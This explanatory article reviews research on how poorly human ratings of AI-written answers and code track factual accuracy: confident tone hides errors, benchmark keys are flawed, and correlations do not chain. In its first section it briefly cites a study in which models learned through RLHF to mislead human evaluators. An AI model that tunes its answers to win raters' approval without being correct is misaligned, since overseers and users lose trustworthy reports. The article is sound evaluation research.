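# Do human judgements of AI-generated text and code track factual accuracy?

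## What a rating measures, what accuracy is, and how the two are compared

In human evaluation, people judge text or code that a language model has written. Developers use these judgements to choose between models, to test automatic metrics and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train models. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in their survey *Evaluation of Text Generation*, called human evaluation the gold standard for almost all text-generation tasks. But a judgement records a person's impression of an output, so someone has to check separately whether the output is correct.

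*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) asked three popular models for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied that he completed it at CMU in 2002 under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The answer is fluent and specific, and the title sounds like that of a machine learning thesis. But the dissertation dates from 2001 and has a different title, and none of the three models got either detail right. A person rating GPT-4o's answer would have to look up the dissertation to know that the answer was wrong.

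### What people rate

A rating here is any recorded judgement of an output: a score, a yes or no on correctness, or a choice between two outputs. Celikyilmaz and colleagues noted that raters sometimes agree with each other more when they compare outputs side by side than when they score them separately, but that the comparison doesn't show how good either output is in absolute terms. A rater choosing between two wrong answers still picks one, so these choices measure overall preference, which may reflect correctness along with tone, length, layout and anything else the rater cares about.

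Perceived correctness is narrower, but it still describes the rater. It is whether the rater believes the output is correct, and measuring it requires asking them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval.

Factual accuracy is whether the claims in a text are true of the world, and the usual way to measure it is to check them one by one against independent evidence. Faithfulness is whether a given source supports the claims, and for that the checker needs only the source. A rating form in the 2020 survey happens to show the difference well. The source is a small data record: a place named Blue Spice, of the type "coffee shop", in the city centre. One of the candidate sentences is "Blue Spice is a pub in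 the city centre." The English is perfect and the sentence is unfaithful. If the owners have since turned the place into a pub, the sentence is unfaithful and true, and the sentence that copies the record correctly is faithful and false. (The survey's own word for agreement with the source is "factuality", which a reader could easily take for truth. Papers differ on this, and it is worth checking each time.)

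For code, the equivalent of factual accuracy is functional correctness, or whether the program does what someone asked for. It is usually measured by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tests used for a well-known collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Each problem comes with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed properly. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch changes that break something else. The model sees neither set, and its change counts as correct only if every test passes.

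Researchers have often not drawn these distinctions. The survey cites a count by Howcroft and colleagues in which a quarter of text-generation papers from the previous twenty years did not name the quality people were asked to rate, and fewer than half defined it.

### Ground truth is a measurement too

Studies compare human ratings with the results of a test suite, an answer key or an expert's considered opinion. They call this reference "ground truth", but it is the best independent record available and can be wrong, as the ratings can.

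*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research-level problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with the specialist's own solution. Where possible, the team had models give numerical answers, so that no LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade a model's output) had to decide whether two formulas were the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong that it had solved correctly. The team went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50. After the runs, an automated check also found two prompts that had left a convention unspecified, so the team widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

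Corrections like this tend to favour the model, because people recheck the key when the model disagrees with it but have no reason to when a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Such a match is very unlikely when the answer is a long decimal, but it will happen often on questions with two options.

The same issue complicates a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Physicists reviewed apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and decided whether the fault lay in the model's answer, the grader, or the question and its key. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the automatic grader awarded zero, although the key's answer, √6·P/18, is the same number. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only four of 152 cases to the model.

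Some of the corrected scores need careful reading, though. GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, went from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, but the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The auditors had examined only questions on which the grader had failed every one of that model's attempts, so removing bad questions from that group will raise the score. The result on CritPt, a set of research-style problems, is easier to interpret. The auditors left the wording of the problems unchanged and graded the answers against solutions they derived themselves. The model scored 82.6% on 56 problems, against a published 32.3% on the full 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the grading, but they did not have the official solutions, so they could not see exactly where those differed from their own.

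Tests for code can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests imported a function by a name missing from the problem description, so valid fixes crashed on the import. OpenAI then recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some of its tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

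An untimed expert with a worked solution is in a much better position to judge an answer than a rater with three minutes, so ground truth deserves more weight than a rating. But the answer key can still be wrong, and a rater who disagrees with it is not necessarily mistaken.

### A hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, raters judge 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. They approve 76 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

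| Invented example | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Raters reject | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree with the ground truth on 76 + 6 = 82 answers. Agreement of 82% sounds respectable, until you notice that a rater who approved everything without reading it would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It takes the agreement that chance alone would produce, here 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered: (0.82 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. The correlation between approval and correctness comes out close to that:

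(76 × 6 − 4 × 14) / √(80 × 20 × 90 × 10) = 400/1200 ≈ 0.33

The approval rate is 90%, but only 80% of the answers are correct, so reporting approval as accuracy would overstate accuracy by ten percentage points.

The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, measures how often people miss mistakes. Here it is 70% (14 out of 20). These raters' rejections are much more informative than their approvals, since six of the ten answers they rejected were wrong, while the chance of an answer being wrong fell only from 20% before rating to about 16% after approval.

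Wen and colleagues call this quantity the human false positive rate, because "positive" in their study means that the rater said yes. Papers on error detectors use the same phrase for the opposite mistake, which is flagging a sound output as wrong. "False alarm rate" is a safer name for how often that happens. If we treat a rejection in the table as an alarm, the false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. People who approve anything that doesn't look odd would produce roughly this pattern of few false alarms and many false approvals.

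Agreement and correlation can also change when the raters' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the model improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, while the raters still approve 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Agreement rises to about 92%, and the correlation falls to about 0.23. The false approval rate stays at 70% because it is calculated only from the wrong answers, so it is the only one of the three that shows the raters have not changed.

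### Measures of correlation

Most studies have scores with more than two values, and they report a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. Four are common.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a plot of one score against the other lie along a straight line. Spearman's does the same after replacing every score with its rank, so it measures only how consistently the two rise together. If five answers have metric scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and human ratings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, both scores rank the answers in the same order, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is 0.93 because the points lie on a curve.

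Kendall's coefficient is the share of answer pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a metric ranks five answers as the raters do, except that it swaps two neighbours, nine of the ten pairs agree and Kendall gives 0.8 (Spearman gives 0.9). A version called tau-b adjusts for ties, which matters when the ratings come from a five-point scale and half the answers have a 4. Rank measures can penalise a metric heavily for misordering things that are nearly equal. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), this is why the organisers of a yearly comparison of translation metrics switched to Pearson in 2014 when scoring whole systems.

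Point-biserial correlation is Pearson's coefficient when one of the two variables is a yes or no, such as whether the answer is correct. It grows with the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, relative to the overall spread of scores. It reaches 1 only if all the correct answers have one score and all the wrong answers another, so it may be modest even when the scores separate correct from wrong answers fairly well. When both variables are yes or no, as in the table above, Pearson, Spearman and tau-b all give the same value, here 0.33.

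The choice of coefficient usually matters less than the choice of which scores to compare. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways of grouping the scores. The first is to pool every output from every system on every question and calculate a single coefficient. The second is to calculate a coefficient among the answers to each question and average the results. The third is to do the same among the outputs of each system. The fourth is to average each system's scores and correlate the averages, which shows whether a metric ranks systems correctly but not how well it scores individual answers.

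A metric's correlation with human ratings can be positive when answers to different questions are pooled, yet negative within each question. For example, people might rate three answers to an easy question 7, 8 and 9, and three answers to a hard one 1, 2 and 3, while a metric scores the first three 9, 8 and 7 and the other three 3, 2 and 1. The Pearson correlation across all six answers is 0.86, because both people and the metric score the easy question's answers higher. Within each question it is −1, so the answer the metric scores highest is always the one people rated lowest.

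Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient on 32 metrics. On a widely used set of news summaries, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and they disagreed more when the grouping differed. Pooling with Pearson separated the metrics most sharply and gave the most stable rankings from one half of the data to the other. That stability is useful for ranking metrics repeatably, but it doesn't make pooling with Pearson the right measure for choosing between answers to one question. Gao and colleagues also cite work on translation by Perrella and colleagues showing that pooled comparisons can be unfair to some metrics. Reporting more than one measure avoids relying on a single choice. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), for example, gives a per-sample Kendall, a pooled Kendall and the share of pairs in which each metric gave the higher score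 to the translation people preferred.

### Why a correlation with ratings does not carry over to accuracy

An automatic metric scores an output without a human rater, for instance by counting the words it shares with a reference (a known good answer) or by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that developers first validated most such metrics by their correlation with human judgements, using different data, different coefficients and raters of varying quality. Readers then tend to reason that a metric tracks accuracy because it tracks the ratings and the ratings track accuracy.

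The chain does not hold in general, and it is possible to say exactly how far it can fail. Let r₁ be the correlation of the metric with the ratings, and r₂ the correlation of the ratings with accuracy, both of them Pearson correlations on the same outputs. The correlation of the metric with accuracy then lies somewhere in the range

r₁·r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.5, which would be decent results in this field, the correlation between the metric and accuracy could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, so the metric might be an excellent guide to accuracy, or it might tend to give wrong answers higher scores.

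The essay *When is correlation transitive* has a short proof, and the proof also shows what the answer depends on. Rescale the metric M, the ratings R and accuracy A so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Now split M into the part that follows the ratings and a leftover U, and do the same for A with a leftover V, where neither leftover correlates with R:

M = r₁·R + √(1 − r₁²)·U

A = r₂·R + √(1 − r₂²)·V

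When we multiply M by A and take the average, the cross terms vanish, so the correlation between M and A is r₁·r₂ plus √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) times the correlation between U and V. The correlation between U and V can be anything from −1 to 1, and those two values give the ends of the range. Both ends are attainable.

U is whatever raises the metric's score beyond what raters like, and V is the part of accuracy that raters fail to see. Where the metric falls in the range depends on how U and V are related. If a metric checked claims against a reliable source, its U would reflect precisely the errors that raters miss, and it would fall near the top. A metric that favoured specific-sounding detail could fall near the bottom, if raters also tend to miss errors in that kind of detail. A study that measures only r₁ provides no information about how U and V are related.

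This also happens in real data. Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* retells an example from Langford, Schwertman and Owens, who used the regular New York Yankees batters of the 2000 season. Triples correlate with base hits at 0.526, and base hits with home runs at 0.293, but triples correlate with home runs at −0.096. Removing one unusual player changes the last figure to 0.067, so the minus sign is not reliable. The example still shows that two moderate correlations do little to determine the third.

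When r₁ and r₂ are both positive, the correlation with accuracy is guaranteed to be positive only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* states this rule for correlations of either sign. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 with accuracy, each would have to be at least about 0.87.

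The essay proves that if the three variables were drawn at random, subject to the two known correlations, the third correlation would average r₁·r₂, or 0.35 in the example above. In that limited sense, the product is what one should expect, and values at the ends of the range are unusual. But ratings, metrics and accuracy are not random draws, and we usually know something about what drives each of them. In a comment under the essay, one reader argued for looking at the causes instead, and the reply conceded that the product is useful only when nothing else is known.

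Wen and colleagues used whether a program passes the two simplest tests in its test suite as a stand-in for human judgement of the program. The stand-in correlated with human evaluations at 0.59, and passing the whole suite, the measure of correctness, correlated with them at 0.49. With these two figures, the formula allows the correlation between the stand-in and correctness to be anything from −0.41 to 0.99. We know it isn't negative only because of how the stand-in is defined, since a program that passes every test must also pass the two simplest.

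The formula also assumes that all three correlations describe the same set of outputs, but r₁ and r₂ often come from different papers, with different models and raters. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations from separate studies would have to be to guarantee a given level for the third. Their result still assumes that each correlation would have held in the other study.

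Raters may agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators' judgements of programs correlated at 0.63 with one another, but at 0.49 with the results of the full test suite. If correctness were the only thing the evaluators had in common, and their mistakes were otherwise independent, their judgements would correlate with one another at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. So they probably had something else in common, and a pilot study suggests it was how they tested the programs. Evaluators tended to write two or three simple tests of their own, without large numbers or long strings in the input. Two people who do that will often reach the same verdict, including on a program that fails only when the input is large.

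## Annotators miss more errors when an answer sounds sure of itself

People mark fewer factual errors in an answer that sounds sure of itself, even when it contains more of them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by changing the tone of model outputs and comparing the errors that crowdworkers marked with the errors the researchers found themselves.

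### Changing the tone

Five models from 2023 responded to ordinary requests to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or explain how to do something. The models were Cohere's Command 6B and Command 52B, MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. To vary the tone, Hosking and colleagues preceded the request with an instruction that the raters did not see. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more varied the complexity of the language, with one for short words suited to a child and one for an expert's technical terms. The four instructions and a baseline with no added instruction produced 1,500 outputs.

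Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the outputs. The first gave each output a quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second marked whether it contained each type of error, and the third rated its assertiveness and complexity. The tone experiment used seven of the ten error types on the full list: repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request (a failure of faithfulness) and self-contradiction. It left out harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, and claiming abilities a chatbot doesn't have, because these had been rare in an earlier round.

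The error markers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. The three authors carefully annotated 300 outputs for each error type to better estimate the true error rates. They call their annotations "expert" but concede that these are not strictly unbiased.

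| Added instruction | Crowd marked a factual error | Experts marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals. Between the uncertain and the assertive outputs, the share in which the crowd marked a factual error fell by more than two-thirds, while the experts' share roughly doubled. If the experts' rates are correct, the false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs the crowd missed) was at least 43% in the uncertain version, 79% at baseline and 91% in the assertive version. These are minimums because they assume that every error the crowd marked was real.

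Inconsistency with the request followed the same pattern. The crowd's rate fell from 8.5% to 2.6%, while the experts' rose from 14.6% to 19.3%. The complexity of the language mattered much less. The crowd marked about as many factual errors in simple outputs as in complex ones, although the experts found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

### A real difference in errors and a perceived one

The instruction to sound uncertain changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. The results therefore don't show that assertive answers are more accurate, as the crowd's column alone suggests, or that uncertainty makes a model more careful, as the experts' column alone might suggest.

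Under that instruction, the models refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% at baseline. Refusals raised the number of irrelevance and formatting errors, because a refusal is off topic and has the wrong format. Hosking and colleagues therefore removed refusals from the main comparison, but the remaining uncertain answers were still shorter and made fewer claims. Command 52B's uncertain answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe, for example, contained a disclaimer about knowing little about sloe gin, two sentences on how distillers make ordinary gin, and a recommendation for a recipe website. The assertive answer gave quantities and numbered steps, any of which could be wrong.

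The annotators judged whole outputs, so the number of claims alone can make a large difference. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims will contain at least one error 26% of the time, and an answer with four claims 11% of the time.

Expert annotations of the same kinds of output show that the crowd was not simply tracking errors. Experts marked more errors in assertive outputs than in uncertain ones, while the crowd marked fewer. The crowd's shortfall relative to the experts grew from about 5 percentage points for uncertain outputs to 16 at baseline and 22 for assertive ones.

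The expert sample is small, though. The 300 outputs cover five versions, or about 60 each before removing refusals. The experts' percentages for factual errors match counts of 6 out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the real increase in errors could be due to chance. The annotators' widening shortfall is harder to explain by chance.

The shortfall may also not be due to tone alone. An answer with more claims takes longer to check, so an annotator with three minutes will check less of it. Separating the effects of tone and length requires answers that differ only in their wording, which a later experiment used.

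### How much factual errors count towards quality scores

In the earlier round, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each error type lowered the overall score. They fitted a Lasso regression to 900 outputs, which came from four of the models and from human-written references. The regression predicts the score as a baseline minus a weight for each error present. It penalises the total size of the weights, so an error type that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero.

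Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the largest effect on the score, and factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the zeros do not show that people are indifferent to errors such as harmful content.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factual accuracy. That seems right as a warning to anyone using the scores to measure accuracy, but there is no agreed figure for how much a factual error *should* lower an overall score. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a product description with one false detail may still be useful. The regression also relied on errors marked by crowdworkers. If they missed most factual errors here too, many outputs counted as error-free were wrong, which would tend to shrink the weight on factual errors. A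 low weight can therefore mean either that people noticed the errors and didn't mind, or that they didn't notice them.

More assertive responses got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this may come from the rating form, where annotators were asked how assertive and persuasive the response was under the label "Persuasiveness". Most people already think of a persuasive answer as close to a good one. At a given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differ in other ways.

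### Planting the errors

Another way to get ground truth is to put the errors in deliberately. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each. Six were about 100 words long: a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, and two without factual errors but in a learner's English, with spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The other six were the same kinds at about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited those that did not fit their intended kind.

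For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an art called "Floga", which combines yoga with playing the flute. The answer with minor errors suggested sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional named John Zen. A reader could reasonably accept this second set of suggestions, so the minor errors are a weaker test than the major ones.

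Comparing every pair in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, GPT-4, Claude-1, and 20 "experts", who judged a sample of 200. The experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which qualified them in English more than in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected score of answer type A against type B is

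E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is the rating, a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. After each comparison, A's rating moves by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected score.

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
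| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

The crowd rated the correct long answer highest, but only by a small margin. Under the formula, their ratings give it an expected score of 0.59 against the long answer with several major errors, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The expected score is 0.83 with the experts' ratings and 0.97 with GPT-4's. The crowd also preferred the long answer with several major errors to the correct short one, while the experts rated the correct short one higher.

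The LLM judges were much better at separating correct answers from badly wrong ones, but some of their ratings were odd. Both rated answers with bad grammar below answers with several major factual errors, and a short correct answer below a long one with several minor errors. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes detected the major errors but still preferred the longer answer.

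Planted errors can test experts as well. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those experts were checking in AI-written research reports. A quarter of the items were hidden claims, and four in five of these hidden claims were unsupported, with errors such as a misattributed citation or an over-generalised finding. The known answers let researchers measure how often experts miss errors without needing a better expert to judge them. Hosking and colleagues had no such check on their own annotations.

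### Scoring accuracy separately

Wu and Aji's remedy was to ask three questions instead of one: which answer is more accurate, which is more helpful, and which is better written. Each question has its own Elo rating, so nobody has to weigh spelling mistakes against false claims.

Rating accuracy separately from overall quality helped GPT-4. On accuracy, it rated the short correct answer (1158) above the long one with several minor errors (993), and the answer with bad grammar (1018) above the one with several major factual errors (794). Its overall ratings had put both pairs in the opposite order. GPT-4 separated accuracy from other qualities best when each question had its own prompt. When all three questions shared a prompt, it again rated an answer with one minor error above the short correct answer on accuracy, by 1221 to 1146. Separate prompts did not fully solve the problem, since the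 ungrammatical answers contained no factual errors and should have matched the correct answer's 1200.

The experts gained little because their overall ratings already followed accuracy closely. The crowd did not improve. On the accuracy question, it scored short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963.

Scoring accuracy separately stops a judge from trading it against style, but it doesn't help a judge who hasn't noticed the error. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though they were marking factual errors as a separate item. They also didn't keep the items fully separate. Some pairs included an output written for a different request, as an attention check. That output should have scored lower only on relevance, but annotators also marked it as having more factual errors and contradictions, which don't depend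 on the request.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) still recommends rating each dimension separately, and also recommends letting annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". The second recommendation may matter more for factual accuracy, because annotators who can't check a claim in the time available currently have to either mark it as wrong or accept it, and will usually accept it.

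### Whether the effect persists

The recent experiment closest to the original question supports a smaller effect of tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of one social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The reasoning was either clean or contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. They varied the tone by using words like "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in another. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (word fragments) on average, so length cannot explain the result.

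People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged items, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. After adjusting for the type of error, the odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. Agreement with the verdict and stated trust in the system did not vary with tone.

Some of the drop of ten percentage points may be fewer false alarms rather than fewer errors caught. People reported an error in about 58% of the flawed items, and the three figures are too low to cover only those, so they appear to include the clean items too. People reported errors in 15.5% of clean items, with a rate of 4% when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and 27% when it did not. They seem to have looked harder for a mistake, or assumed there was one, when they disliked the conclusion.

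Omissions were the hardest errors to catch, with a detection rate of 39.4%, compared with 69.0% for contradictions and 66.3% for invented details. Tone also affected the detection of omissions most. Omissions were also hardest for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more specific question improved detection, as it had helped GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's study. An LLM judge caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three error types, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

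Park and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that readers still respond to tone. It is weaker evidence about how many errors people miss in factual answers from 2026 models, because it used moral judgements and GPT-4V, a 2023 model, wrote the original reasoning.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that a model's tone is only a weak guide to whether its answer is right. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, picking the more hedged one as wrong would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

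People do respond to well-placed hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers knew which of an AI partner's turns were wrong and added hedges only to those. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%, while the drop for the hedged wrong turns was not statistically significant. So a model that simply hedges more could lead people to reject correct answers without helping them catch many more errors.

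The effect of a hedge also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people a hard trivia question and only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged opening in Japanese than in English. People relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to a separate set of questions were wrong about 15% of the time, so that rate of reliance is not obviously excessive.

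Training may discourage useful hedges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, and found that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge.

Annotators rarely learn which errors they missed, so experience with a model may not teach them to discount a misleading tone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning, though they did not vary tone. In one experiment, people discussed a series of questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. Those who saw the correct answer after each question later followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Those who did not see the answers followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable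 one 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

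## Lay readers cannot reliably tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones

The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were looking for errors and could search the web, whereas most people read an AI answer because they have a question. Ordinary readers who are shown a mix of right and wrong answers do only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Longer explanations make these readers more confident without improving their accuracy.

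### Answers to patients' questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 anonymous questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. The questions were divided equally among six areas, including symptoms, medication and surgery. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds sensible and careful to a reader without medical training.

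Four physicians from Stanford and UCSF graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1). The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as accurate, and the other 44% counted as inaccurate. "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, so an answer with three maybes and a yes (9 points) counted as inaccurate even though no physician had found an error in it.

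Shekar and colleagues then picked 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers, and recruited three groups of 100 people online. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and was right 50% to 53% of the time. The second group (96 people after screening) did not know the source of the answers. They marked each answer as valid or not, and rated the other items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

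| Readers' judgement | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers slightly above the inaccurate ones on validity, trust and completeness, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With only 30 answers of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a small real difference. Even if the gap in the table is real, it is too small to be much use. If half the AI answers were accurate, an answer that a reader judged "valid" would have a 52% chance of being accurate.

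For the last three items, participants imagined asking their own doctor the question. They leaned towards following inaccurate advice (3.85), about as much towards searching for more information (3.88), and somewhat less towards seeking medical attention (3.66). Shekar and colleagues describe this as a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary care. That description goes further than the data, because the physicians graded accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer was, but not harm or whether a visit was necessary. Patients who search for more information or see a doctor after getting a poor answer may also discover the mistake.

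The doctors' answers are a weak benchmark. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, notes that doctors tend to volunteer such replies to be useful, and may not have given their best or most thorough answer. Some are visibly hasty, such as the one on taping fingers, which has several typing errors. Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97, against 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of AI answer), so they may have preferred the AI answers largely because the writing was clearer.

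The accuracy labels used as ground truth may also be biased, because the four physicians who assigned them knew they were grading an AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and rated the AI answers significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians graded the same material without knowing who had written it and found no significant difference in accuracy. The first four may therefore have graded the AI too harshly, and some answers labelled inaccurate may have been better than their label.

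### What the model's own confidence adds

A cleaner test uses questions with a definite answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose, after rescaling the probabilities for A to D to add up to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots don't normally show these probabilities, and participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation. They then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

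Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence (AUC) | Readers' confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
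| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (a small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The validity judgements in the medical experiment score about 0.54 on the same measure if ties count as half, so the two studies agree fairly well, although yes-or-no judgements are cruder than probabilities. Readers have only a slight ability to recognise a wrong answer, and the models contained information about their own reliability that did not reach the reader.

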